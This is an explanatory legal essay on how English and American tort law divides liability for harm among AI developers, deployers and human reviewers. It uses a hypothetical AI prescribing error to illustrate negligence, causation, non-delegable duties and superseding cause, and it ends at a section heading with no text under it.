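# Dividing Responsibility for Harm Between Human Reviewers and AI Systems

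## How joint human and AI pipelines work, and how tort law assigns a loss

In a joint pipeline, an AI produces an output or takes an action, and a person has some chance to correct it before or while it takes effect. For example, a program marks a suspicious patch on a scan or drafts a contract, and a person approves or changes the result. A program may also steer a car along a motorway while a person watches, ready to step in. A growing number of jobs include this kind of checking. When a joint pipeline injures someone, a court may have to decide who compensates the victim.

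The parties who might have to pay are usually the reviewer, the developer and the deployer. The reviewer is the person who approved, edited or supervised the AI's output. The developer is the company that built and supplied the AI system. The deployer is the organisation that put the system to use and set the conditions of review, and it is often the reviewer's employer.

The rules for choosing among them come mostly from tort law, the part of private law that makes one person compensate another for harm even if they have no contract. Judges in England and the United States built most of it long before computers existed. Few claims about AI have reached the courts so far, so lawyers reason largely by analogy from older cases about doctors, machines and employees.

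### Approving, editing and supervising

In some pipelines, a person must approve the software's output before it reaches the patient. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked, or a pharmacist releases an order that software has drafted. How well the reviewer can check the output depends on what else they can see. A radiologist can read afresh the same scan that the software analysed. A pharmacist who sees only the finished order, without the patient's weight or kidney function, can check little more than whether the order looks normal.

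Lawyers and programmers more often edit AI drafts. They ask for a brief or a block of code, then keep some of it, rewrite some and delete the rest. A mistake in the final version may have come from the AI's draft, from the person's changes, or from a passage the person never read closely. Saved versions show what the editor changed, but they are poor evidence of what the editor read. Some lawyers have filed court papers citing cases that an AI invented, and SCL's summary, *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), treats those filings as proof that a lawyer who relies on AI keeps full professional responsibility.

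A driver using automated steering, or a pilot using autopilot, supervises a machine whose actions are already taking effect, so the person approves them by doing nothing. To prevent harm, the person has to notice the problem, work out what is wrong and take over, sometimes within seconds. The driver can't put the decision off, whereas a radiologist in doubt can, at least in principle, set a scan aside and come back to it.

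These roles differ in when a person can intervene, and a profession can move from one role to another. A programmer who used to edit suggested lines of code may now supervise an AI agent, giving it a goal and checking its work as it proceeds. Reviewers in every role are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, over other evidence.

### Why the AI has no share of its own

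The law cannot assign an AI system a share of the blame, because the system has no legal personality. A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties in its own name, such as a human being, a company or a city council. Software cannot own money or take out insurance, and a victim cannot sue it. Any part of a loss that might be attributed to the AI must therefore fall on the developer, the deployer or the reviewer, or stay with the victim if none of them is liable.

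In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to explore an "electronic personality" for robots that make autonomous decisions. Experts in robotics and AI objected in an open letter, and by 2020 the Parliament had dropped the idea, reasoning that harm from AI is "nearly always the result of someone building, deploying or interfering with the systems". Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, recounts this history and argues more broadly that harm passes through an AI system but originates in human conduct. These cases are hard because that conduct is spread over many people, and a court that thinks of the system as an autonomous agent may fail to trace the harm back to any of them.

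AI personhood also faces an economic objection. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), treats it as a grant of limited liability. Creating an AI entity costs almost nothing, so an owner could split one business into many such entities, each holding very little money. A victim could then sue the entity but would recover little.

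Between 2022 and 2024, the American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws denying AI legal personhood. An Ohio bill would expressly prohibit AI systems from bearing liability, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). Tony Rost, in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), criticises such laws for permanently settling a scientific question about machine consciousness that is still open. He wants legislatures to revisit them after a fixed period. He accepts that companies should not be able to shift liability onto their software, and thinks an expiry date is compatible with that aim.

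California chose a narrower rule. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or company. A developer can therefore still argue that the reviewer who approved the output was at fault, and the reviewer can argue the same about the developer.

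### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, attempts to apply ordinary tort law to AI in detail. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published the final text in July 2026, after a public consultation early that year. The Taskforce is a group of judges, barristers and technology lawyers that an industry panel set up to clarify how English law applies to new technologies. It is part of LawtechUK, a programme funded by a grant from the Ministry of Justice. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls is the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs the Taskforce. He announced the project in March 2025 and said that perhaps the strongest reason for it was that businesses did not know how and when the makers and users of AI tools might be liable (Vos, 2025, *Speech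 by the Master of the Rolls to the LawTech UK Conference*).

The statement does not bind any court. *FutureProof* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, quotes the Taskforce's warning that the text "is not intended to be legal advice". The statement will probably still carry weight. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The senior judge who chairs the Taskforce also runs the civil courts that will hear these claims.

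Its main conclusion is that English law can deal with most AI harms without a new liability regime. The Taskforce exists partly to promote the use of English law, which gives it some reason to find that law adequate. The reasoning on specific doctrines is conventional, which makes it a good guide to where an English judge would start. The paper has no authority in the United States, where the basic concepts are similar but the details vary by state.

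### Negligence

Contracts come first in the Taskforce's scheme. A hospital and a software company can agree in advance who will bear which losses, and the Taskforce expects such terms to decide most disputes inside the supply chain. But the injured patient is not a party to that agreement, so the patient's claim against the software company has to be in tort.

The usual basis for a claim is negligence, which is carelessness that harms someone the careless person had a duty to protect. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's account of the statement, says the victim must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably careful person in the same role would have done. The victim must also prove that this failure caused the loss, and that the defendant could have foreseen that kind of loss.

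A reviewer's duty is rarely in dispute. A radiologist owes the patient the same duty with or without software. The developer's duty is less certain. The Taskforce believes that a company that makes a specialised scan-reading tool may owe the patient a duty if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make errors, that radiologists would find them difficult to detect, and that they would cause harm. The condition about detection ties the developer's duty to the reviewer's abilities, so a company whose tool makes glaring mistakes could argue that it was entitled to expect a radiologist to catch them.

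Many AI products also have more than one developer. One company may train a general-purpose model, and another may build a medical application on it. The Taskforce thinks the general model's maker is unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not foresee, which leaves the application's developer more exposed to liability. A&O Shearman call this developer the "squeezed middle" because it may be liable to those downstream and unable to pass the cost to its own supplier.

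Because negligence depends on fault, it can also leave a victim without compensation. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, describes a case in which a clinician reasonably relies on an AI tool, but the output is wrong and the patient is harmed. The clinician will argue that they were not careless, and if the court agrees, the claim against them fails. The patient must then seek compensation from whoever made or supplied the tool.

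### Product liability

A claim against the maker is easier if the tool counts as a product. Product liability is strict, so the victim must prove that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, whose drafters had physical goods in mind, governs these claims in Great Britain. The Taskforce concludes that the Act will generally cover AI inside a physical product and will not cover software on its own. Clyde & Co infer that a scanner with built-in AI might qualify, while a chatbot that a doctor consults probably would not.

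That distinction is hard to defend on safety grounds, since the same faulty program can injure a patient whether it is supplied inside a machine or over the internet. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) describes the Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. The Commission, which recommends law reforms, has since published a consultation paper that covers digital products.

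European Union member states have until 9 December 2026 to write Directive 2024/2853 into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that, under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses. A developer of prescribing software could therefore face strict liability in France but only a negligence claim in England.

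### The employer's liability and the non-delegable duty

Reviewers seldom have enough money to pay for a serious injury, and victims usually sue the employer. Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. For example, if a hospital's radiologist carelessly approves a false result, the hospital is liable for any resulting harm.

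Vicarious liability, however, requires a human wrongdoer. An AI is not a person and cannot commit a tort, so the hospital cannot be vicariously liable for the AI. If the tool was wrong and every employee was careful, the patient has no claim under this doctrine.

The non-delegable duty can fill that gap. Some organisations owe a duty so closely tied to their role that they remain responsible even when they give the work to someone else. Examples include an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to its patients. The Taskforce, which added this topic only after its consultation, gives the example of an NHS trust, one of the public bodies that run hospitals in England's National Health Service. The trust buys an AI diagnostic tool from an outside developer, and a fault in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot escape liability by proving that the defect was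 the developer's fault. The barrister Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* that this is because diagnosis is an integral part of the care for which the trust has assumed responsibility.

Law firms differ in how confidently they read the passage. A&O Shearman writes that the trust "could be" liable even if it took all reasonable steps, while Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) uses the word "likely". On either reading the patient gains a good deal, because one defendant with money must answer the claim and the patient does not have to find out what went wrong inside the developer's company.

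The trust can then try to recover its loss from the developer. The developer may have agreed by contract to cover such losses, and Clyde & Co advise hospitals to negotiate such a term. Otherwise the trust can claim a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. This lets a party that is liable to the victim recover part of the compensation, but only from others who are liable for the same damage, and a court sets the percentage shares. If the developer was careful and its software is not a "product", the trust may have to bear the whole loss.

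### The prescription example

To compare these rules, suppose a hospital licenses an AI system that reads patients' records and drafts their prescriptions. The AI drafts an order for 50 milligrams of a drug for a patient whose proper dose is 5. A pharmacist employed by the hospital sees the order in a queue and approves it. The patient receives the 50 milligrams and suffers a loss of $1,000,000 in medical costs, lost earnings and lasting injury.

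The developer is the software company that built the prescribing system and sold it to the hospital. The hospital is the deployer and the pharmacist's employer. The pharmacist is the reviewer, in the approving role. The patient did nothing wrong. A real hospital would normally have a doctor sign the order and a nurse give the drug, and either might have caught the error, but the example leaves them out to keep the parties to three.

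Each of the three could have acted differently. The developer could have programmed the system to check every draft against the drug's published dose range and withhold any order outside it. The developer could also have tested the system on patients with unusual doses, such as small children, and warned hospitals about any misplaced decimal points it found.

The hospital could have run the system on old records before using it for new patients. It could have installed a dose alarm that did not depend on the AI, trained its pharmacists in the system's known weaknesses, and given them enough time for each order.

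The pharmacist could have calculated the dose independently, compared it with the patient's earlier prescriptions, phoned the ward, or refused to approve the order. Some of those steps depended on the time and information the hospital provided. A pharmacist with several minutes and the full record can recalculate a dose, but one with twenty seconds and a single line of text can do little except notice that 50 is an unusual number for that drug.

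## Whether a better review would have prevented the harm

A pharmacist who approves an order without reading it is careless, but an injured patient must also prove that the carelessness caused the injury. The usual test is but-for causation, under which an act or omission is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. When a reviewer is accused of missing an error, the court must decide what a careful review of the same output would have found, and whether it would have found it in time to prevent the harm. Because the comparison is with a careful reviewer, a pharmacist cannot avoid liability by arguing that they approve every order and would have approved this one too.

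English courts have faced this kind of question about human screeners. *Penney and Others v East Kent Health Authority* (1999) concerned three women who developed cervical cancer after a Kent hospital reported their smear tests as negative. The Court of Appeal asked what was on the slide, what a screener taking reasonable care would have seen, and whether a competent screener who saw it could have passed the slide. The BMJ reported that two cytologists testified for the health authority at the trial that they would not have expected routine screening to pick up such abnormalities. The women still won, and according to HSJ's *Legal briefing*, the appeal judges held that a competent screener would have referred the slides to a supervisor.

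The answers to those questions about carelessness also largely settle causation. If a careful screener would have seen the abnormality, a careful review would have caught it. But causation is a separate question when the carelessness lies in how the reviewer worked. For example, approving an order after one second is careless even if a longer look would have revealed nothing.

### The detection-rate example

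There is often little evidence about a single order, so the parties may have to argue from rates. Suppose the prescribing AI drafts 200 wrong orders, and each one the pharmacist misses injures one patient. A careless pharmacist catches 70% of them and misses 60, while a careful pharmacist would catch 90% and miss 20. Careful review would therefore have prevented 40 of the 60 injuries, or two thirds.

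Civil courts decide on the balance of probabilities, treating a fact as proved if it is more likely than not. Suppose 60 patients were harmed and careful review would have saved 40 of them. If nothing else distinguishes the patients, each has a two-thirds chance of being one of the 40, so all 60 can recover their whole loss, including the 20 whom careful review would not have saved.

If a careful pharmacist would catch only 80% of the errors, 40 would get through, and careful review would have prevented 20 of the 60 injuries, or one third. All 60 claims against the pharmacist then fail, even though the carelessness caused 20 of the injuries.

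| Share of errors a careful review catches | Errors it lets through | Injuries it would have prevented, out of 60 | But-for test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 40 (two thirds) | Met |
| 85% | 30 | 30 (half) | Not met |
| 80% | 40 | 20 (one third) | Not met |

In general, if *c* is the share of errors that the careless reviewer catches and *r* the share that a careful one would catch, the preventable fraction is (*r* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). This exceeds one half only if the careless reviewer misses more than twice as many errors as a careful one would. English judges use a version of this threshold, the "doubles the risk" test, in asbestos cases. The UK Supreme Court described it in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), where a factory's asbestos had raised a worker's risk of a fatal cancer from 24 to 28.39 cases per million. The trial judge held that this 18% increase fell far short of doubling the risk.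 The worker's family eventually won, but only under a special rule discussed below.

The example assumes that careful review catches every error that careless review does. That may be false, because a pharmacist who recalculates every dose might overlook a duplicate order that a hurried colleague happens to notice. Dropping the assumption can only help the patient, since a careful reviewer who misses 40 errors in total can have missed at most 40 of the 60 that caused injury. The preventable share is therefore at least 20 out of 60 and could be higher. A patient in the 80% version could still win with evidence that careful pharmacists find different errors from careless ones.

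Small disagreements about the detection rate of a careful reviewer can decide a case. National standards published in 1996 expected cervical screeners to detect 85% to 96% of abnormal smears, according to Insurance Times. If a careless screener detected 80%, a careful one who detected 85% would have found a quarter of the missed abnormal smears, while one who detected 96% would have found four fifths.

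Lawyers also disagree about whether a rate can prove anything about one person. *Sienkiewicz* contains the remark that the law of causation "does not deal in certainties; it deals in probabilities". *Expert Evidence, "Naked Statistics" and Standards of Proof*, an article on the case, argues that a judge need only believe causation is more likely than not, but that the weight of the evidence determines whether that belief is justified. An average over 200 assorted errors carries little weight in a dispute about one of them. A tenfold overdose of a common drug is much easier to spot than the average prescribing error, so in a case about such an overdose, a court should prefer evidence about errors of that kind.

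### Errors that are hard to detect

The harder an error is to detect, the weaker the case against the reviewer. Suppose the AI picks a dose that is wrong only because of an unusual interaction, and careful pharmacists would notice one such error in five. If a pharmacist approves the dose without reading it, *c* is zero and the preventable fraction is *r*, or one in five. The claim against the pharmacist still fails, because a careful review would probably have missed the error too.

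Any carelessness by the developer that produced the wrong dose is still a but-for cause, because the patient would have been safe if the draft had been correct. The Taskforce ties the developer's duty partly to how hard errors are to detect, so a subtle error strengthens the claim against the developer. It also weakens the claim against the reviewer, which may leave only the claim against the developer. If the error is glaring, both parties' faults can be but-for causes, and the developer will argue that the approval was a superseding cause, which would end the developer's liability.

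Whether the hospital's conduct caused the harm depends on what the pharmacist would have found with more time. If the pharmacist did everything possible in the twenty seconds allowed but would have found the error in two minutes, the pharmacist was not careless. The time limit was a but-for cause of the harm, and the patient's complaint is against the hospital that set it.

### Two failed safeguards and material contribution

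Sometimes two parties are careless and each can say that its own care would have made no difference. Suppose nobody could have predicted the AI's wrong dose, but the developer carelessly left the patient's kidney results off the approval screen, and no pharmacist could have spotted the error without them. The pharmacist approved the order without looking at the screen. Including the results would not have helped because the pharmacist never looked, and looking would not have helped because the results were missing. Neither failure is a but-for cause, although the patient would have been safe if both had been careful.

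In English law, the principle of material contribution to damage can relax the but-for test when several wrongdoers combine to produce one harm. The Taskforce added this principle to the final version of its statement. Mandagere says that it applies only where there are several wrongdoers and the damage would not have occurred without their collective conduct. The kidney-results case meets those conditions. Mishcon de Reya described the principle more narrowly, as applying where no single contribution was necessary or sufficient for the harm. The kidney-results case does not meet that condition, because either failure was enough to let the wrong dose through.

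The Taskforce's own illustration leaves the same doubt. *New tech, old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes two waste plants, one staffed by people and one run by an AI, that carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push pollution over a threshold. If the river needed both discharges to cross the threshold, each plant is already a but-for cause and the principle is not needed. The principle would matter if there were three plants and any two discharges would have been enough. A court would probably not let two careless parties escape liability by blaming each other, but a patient's lawyer could not be certain of that.

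Material contribution does not help the patient in the 80% version of the detection example. A careful pharmacist would probably have missed the error too, so the patient cannot show that the pharmacist's carelessness contributed to this particular injury.

### Increased risk and loss of chance

The special rule for asbestos goes further. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and scientists could not identify whose fibres caused the cancer. The House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed the workers to recover damages from any employer that had materially increased the risk. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce suggested the "black box" nature of AI might lead a court to depart from the usual approach to causation in a similar way.

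Applying the rule to a claim against a reviewer would be a stretch. Lord Rodger described it as a rule for claimants who have proved all they possibly can and cannot prove more because of the state of science, but researchers can measure how often careful pharmacists notice a certain error. The rule is more likely to apply to a claim against a developer, if nobody can establish whether more careful training would have prevented the output. Even then, the claim could still fail, because Lord Hoffmann later confined the rule to rival causes that operate in the same way.

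Courts can also treat the lost opportunity as the injury. Under the doctrine of loss of chance, a claimant recovers a fraction of the loss equal to the chance the defendant destroyed. English courts have long allowed this in some settings, including for a contestant who lost the chance to win a beauty contest, but they have refused to extend it to patients whose doctors' delay reduced their odds of recovery. Many American states allow such patients to claim.

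In the 80% version, the patient who lost $1,000,000 would receive something instead of nothing, but the amount depends on whether the chance is measured before the review or after the injury. Measured before the review, the chance of catching the error falls from 80% to 70% because of carelessness, so the patient would receive a tenth of the loss, or $100,000. Measured after the injury, the chance that careful review would have prevented it is one third, so the patient would receive $333,333. The second figure makes more sense as compensation. If all 60 injured patients had the same loss and each received a third of it, the total would be $20 million, which equals the loss from the 20 extra injuries.

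### Opaque models and review logs

The model's opacity is a bigger obstacle to suing the developer than to suing the reviewer. To show that better testing would have prevented the draft of 50 milligrams, the patient may need to know why the model produced it. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that the reasoning between input and output may not be recoverable afterwards. For the claim against the pharmacist, the patient needs to know only what was on the screen and how a careful pharmacist would have interpreted it.

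A review log can help show whether the reviewer was careless if it records the AI system's output, the patient information on display, how long the order was open, and any warnings the reviewer dismissed. An approval after three seconds is good evidence of carelessness, but it is not evidence that a longer look would have found the error.

An expert could test whether other pharmacists would have objected to the order that led to the harm by mixing it into a batch of ordinary ones, giving them the batch without telling them what to look for, and counting how many object. The claimants in *Penney, Palmer and Cannon v East Kent Health Authority* (2000) relied on similar evidence. Medical Law Reports lists among the issues in that case the relevance of results from screeners in an expert's laboratory who examined the slides.

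Experts can also experiment on the AI. Mills & Reeve explain that the Taskforce expects them to vary the prompts and see what the system produces. This works best if someone has kept the original input and the version of the model that was running, because a later version may behave differently. Enyo Law advise lawyers to consider early how to preserve audit logs, metadata, test documents and model cards (developers' summaries of what a model can do and where it fails).

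Missing records can count against a defendant. Under the principle of "claimant benevolence", which Mandagere traces to *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a court views the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically if the defendant's breach made the facts hard to prove. The principle could help a patient if a developer should have ensured that the system recorded its inputs, or if a professional should have written down why they trusted an output. But the patient must first show that the defendant had a duty to keep the record.

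### Measuring responsibility by degrees

The but-for test gives only a yes or a no. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) offers a scale. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. When the result is 6 to 5, each winning vote is already decisive, so each voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1.

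In the prescription example, if either a dose-range check by the developer or a careful reading by the pharmacist would have stopped the order, each omission scores 1. In the kidney-results case, correcting one party's failure would have mattered only if the other's were also corrected, so each scores 1/2. Here the measure identifies both parties as causes, while the but-for test finds none. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

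The scores are not shares of a loss, however, since two parties who each score 1 cannot each pay 100%. The measure also counts changes without considering their size. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses only under the combined load, both get the same score. Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights, but somebody then has to choose them, which is most of what a court does when it divides a loss.

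They handle uncertainty with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which averages a person's responsibility over the situations that person considered possible or should have. In one of their examples, which uses the same arithmetic as the 80% version above, spraying a cornfield raises a neighbour's risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbour then catches a cold, the degree of blame of the person who sprayed is one third.

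Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that existing methods of this kind tend to blame whoever contributes most to a task. They propose asking instead whether a person working alone would have made the same mistake. If so, and the AI had referred the case to a person, they hold that person responsible. This is nearly the reverse of the but-for test, under which a reviewer is not liable for an error that careful review would have missed.

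*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) measures how much a person adds to a system's decisions on average. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. If Y is the machine's recommendation and Z is the final action, human responsibility is H(Z|Y)/H(Z), the share of the uncertainty about the action that remains once the recommendation is known. The score ranges from 0 for someone who always follows the machine to 1 for someone whose decisions are unrelated to the machine's.

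Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a model of a weapon system in which a human makes the final decision to fire and uses all the available information ideally. Once the machine was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, the human's score fell below 20%, and above three times it was close to zero. An ideal operator with full authority to override such a machine would hardly ever have good reason to. This result should concern hospitals that count on a reviewer to correct a much more accurate tool.

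The score is a poor guide to liability in a particular case because it is an average over many decisions. A pharmacist who rightly follows the AI nearly all the time might still be able to catch a tenfold overdose. The model also leaves out time pressure and assumes that performance is stable. The formula doesn't distinguish good judgement from noise, since a reviewer who tossed a coin would score 1. If a court set damages by the score, the most careless reviewer, who approved every recommendation unread, would score 0 and owe nothing.

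## When a reviewer's approval ends the developer's liability

Suppose the patient proves that the developer and the pharmacist were both careless, and that either could have prevented the overdose by taking proper care. The developer can still argue that the pharmacist's approval was a superseding cause that ended the developer's liability. If the court agrees, the developer pays nothing, and the patient must recover the whole $1,000,000 from the pharmacist and the hospital. If the court disagrees, the developer stays liable and the court then divides the loss by percentage.

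### The American and English tests

American judges often start from the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 440 of the Second Restatement (1965) defines a superseding cause as one that frees the earlier wrongdoer from liability. Section 442 lists the factors that decide whether a later act does this, and the Indiana Supreme Court quoted four of them in *Control Techniques, Inc. v. Johnson* (2002). A later act is more likely to be superseding if it caused a different kind of harm from the one the original carelessness threatened, if it looks extraordinary in hindsight, or if it had nothing to do with the situation the original carelessness created. The other factor is whether the later person did something or failed to act.

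These factors mostly count against the developer when a pharmacist overlooks a wrong dose. An overdose is exactly the harm that a wrong dose threatens. Pharmacists do overlook errors, and this one had a wrong order to review only because the software had drafted it. The pharmacist's fault is failing to catch the error, which is an omission, although the developer could argue that approving an order is an act.

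Under Section 452, a wrongdoer normally remains liable even if someone else later fails to prevent the harm. The exception is when the duty to prevent it has shifted to that other person, because of a lapse of time or for some other reason. The South Dakota Supreme Court applied that exception in *Braun v. New Hope Township*. A farmer's tractor had broken a "road closed" sign in the middle of a road. The township put the sign back, but at the side of the road and lower than before, and a month later there was an accident. The majority held that the township's bad repair freed the farmer from liability, while a dissenting judge thought the exception did not apply.

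An AI developer would likewise have to show that responsibility for the dose had passed to the hospital. That would be easier if the hospital had discovered the misplaced decimal points and taken on the job of fixing them, and harder if the developer still ran and updated the software.

Section 34 of the Third Restatement replaces the list of factors with a single test. When an independent act also helped to cause the harm, the original wrongdoer is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its conduct wrongful. A court would therefore ask why it was careless to release software that could confuse 5 milligrams with 50. It was careless because a pharmacist might not notice the error and a patient might take the drug, which is what happened. A Texas Law Review note, *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, quotes Judge Richard Posner's examples of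 the same idea. A patient's suicide does not relieve a hospital of liability for carelessly failing to watch the patient, and a tiger's attack does not relieve a zoo of liability for letting the tiger out.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, object that the Third Restatement treats someone who creates the conditions for another person's wrong like someone who injures the victim directly. Their objection seems weaker for a prescribing tool than for a shop that carelessly sells a knife, because the developer's software generated the dose that injured the patient.

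In English law, a later act that breaks the chain of causation is called a *novus actus interveniens*, "a new intervening act". Judges have no fixed list of factors for identifying one, but they consider how foreseeable the later act was, and they are more willing to free the original wrongdoer if it was deliberate or reckless. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce gives the example of a knife manufacturer, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The manufacturer presumably knows that some people will misuse its products, but a criminal's independent decision to stab someone will probably break the chain. The Taskforce would treat a bad actor's misuse of AI similarly, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the defendant should have prevented the misuse.

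Older American cases drew the same line between carelessness and intention. In one, a railway company carelessly spilled petrol in a street. The court would have held the company liable if a man had ignited the petrol while lighting a cigar, but not if he had done so on purpose. Most American courts now ask whether the later act was foreseeable, even if it was a crime.

### Inspectors, doctors and people who know the danger

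English and American courts have long had to decide who is liable when a product passes through someone else's hands before it harms the victim. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the foundation of modern British negligence law, a woman said she had drunk ginger beer from a bottle that contained a decomposed snail. The bottle was opaque, so nobody could have seen inside before it was opened. The House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes a duty to the consumer if it intends its goods to arrive as they left the factory, "with no reasonable possibility of intermediate examination". A prescribing tool is different because its developer sells it on the understanding that a pharmacist will examine every order.

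The possibility that a reviewer could examine the output should not be enough to free the developer from liability. It matters more whether the developer could reasonably expect an examination that would reveal the defect. A reviewer who spends twenty seconds on one line of text may not find it, and a developer that knows how hospitals use its product should know this.

American courts apply a special "learned intermediary" rule to prescription drugs. A drug company normally has to warn the prescribing doctor (the intermediary) rather than the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and can judge whether the drug is worth the risk. If the company adequately warned the doctor, it has met its duty to warn, and a patient who never heard about a side effect must seek compensation from the doctor.

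The learned intermediary rule lets a drug maker meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, but it does not protect a company that sells a contaminated batch. A draft order with the wrong dose resembles a contaminated batch more than a known side effect, so the rule may not protect a software developer who argues that the pharmacist reviewing the draft fills the doctor's role. The warning must also be adequate. A drug label lists the side effects and the patients most at risk, whereas a notice that AI can make mistakes does not help the pharmacist decide which orders to recalculate.

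A maker has a better chance of escaping liability if the person in the middle actually knew about the danger. New York's highest court considered such a case in *McLaughlin v. Mine Safety Appliances Co.* (1962). Firemen fetched heating blocks to warm a six-year-old girl who had nearly drowned. A nurse put the blocks directly against the girl's body, causing third-degree burns. Quimbee's *McLaughlin v. Mine Safety Appliances Co* reports that the warning to add insulation appeared only on the containers, and that the firemen had taken the blocks out before handing them to the nurse.

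The court overturned the girl's award against the distributor. According to LexPlug's summary, the distributor's liability ends if an intermediary who actually knows the danger is grossly negligent and passes the product on without a warning. Judge Van Voorhis dissented because he considered the blocks dangerous unless wrapped and did not think the fireman's negligence broke the chain of causation. His view has some appeal, because the distributor could have put the warning on the blocks themselves, where the nurse would have seen it.

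### Superseding cause after comparative fault

The doctrine of superseding cause developed when courts had few ways to divide a loss. A defendant only slightly at fault might have to pay for the whole loss, often with no right to recover any of it from a much more careless wrongdoer. A judge could spare that defendant by ruling that the other person's conduct was a superseding cause. Most American states now use comparative fault, under which a jury assigns each party a percentage of the fault, and some courts see little remaining need for the older doctrine.

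The Connecticut Supreme Court partly abandoned the doctrine of superseding cause in *Barry v. Quality Steel Products, Inc.* (2003). Two carpenters had fallen from a roof when the platform under them collapsed. One of the platform's brackets was 10% to 12% thinner than the maker's specification. The maker blamed the carpenters' employer for failing to provide other fall protection, and a co-worker who may have attached the brackets with nails much smaller than the label recommended. The jury found that the bracket was defective and that the defect was a proximate cause of the accident, meaning a cause close enough to the harm to count in law. But it also found that the conduct of the employer and its workers was a superseding cause, so the maker owed nothing.

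The court ordered a new trial. It thought that making all careless parties pay in proportion to their fault was inconsistent with excusing one of them because someone else was careless later, and that the doctrine put too much weight on the order of events. The facts resemble those of a joint pipeline because the maker of a defective product blamed people who had ignored its instructions. However, the ruling covers only later negligence. In *Snell v. Norwalk Yellow Cab, Inc.* (2019), the same court held that a third party's criminally reckless conduct can still be a superseding cause.

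The Indiana court in *Control Techniques* kept the doctrine of superseding cause but treated it as part of foreseeability. A worker suffered serious burns while measuring the voltage of a circuit breaker. The jury awarded $2,000,000 and put 80% of the fault on the company that installed the breaker, 15% on the worker and 5% on the company that designed and built it. The designer owed $100,000 and appealed because the trial judge refused to give the jury a separate instruction on superseding cause.

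The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the award. It held that the state's Comparative Fault Act "did not affect" the doctrine, but that the doctrine adds nothing to the ordinary requirement of foreseeability. The jury assigns the designer a percentage of fault if the designer could reasonably have foreseen the installer's mistake; otherwise, the designer's share is zero. The designer's 5% share shows that a jury can treat the later party's mistake as far more serious and still hold the original wrongdoer partly liable.

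Developers will prefer to cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Co. v. Sofec, Inc.* (1996), in which the original wrongdoers' liability did end. An Exxon oil tanker broke away from its mooring in a storm. Within about an hour the captain had the ship in a safe position, heading out to sea. For the next hour and a half he failed to have anyone plot its position, then he turned towards the shore and ran onto a reef. Exxon sued the companies that made and operated the mooring, arguing that comparative fault had made superseding cause obsolete in shipping law. The Court unanimously disagreed, and Exxon recovered nothing for the ship. The justices saw no conflict between the two doctrines, because damages are divided only among parties whose fault was a proximate cause. The companies told the Court that at least 44 of the 46 states with comparative fault still applied superseding cause, and Exxon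 did not dispute this.

*Exxon* supports the developer less than it first appears to. The careless captain worked for the company claiming compensation, whereas the injured patient did nothing wrong. The lower courts also found the captain's negligence extraordinary. He had time, a crew and a ship out of immediate danger, and his decision not to plot the ship's position had nothing to do with the broken mooring. A pharmacist who approves a wrong draft, by contrast, is responding to the developer's mistake. *Exxon* would be a closer match if the hospital had noticed the error and cancelled the order, and a pharmacist had carelessly reinstated it days later.

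*The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* concludes that superseding cause will rarely free AI developers from all liability and that human mistakes will instead reduce their share of it. This is probably right for ordinary carelessness. But many states still recognize the doctrine, and the facts of *Exxon* show that an extreme enough mistake can free the earlier wrongdoer.

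### Four versions of the prescription example

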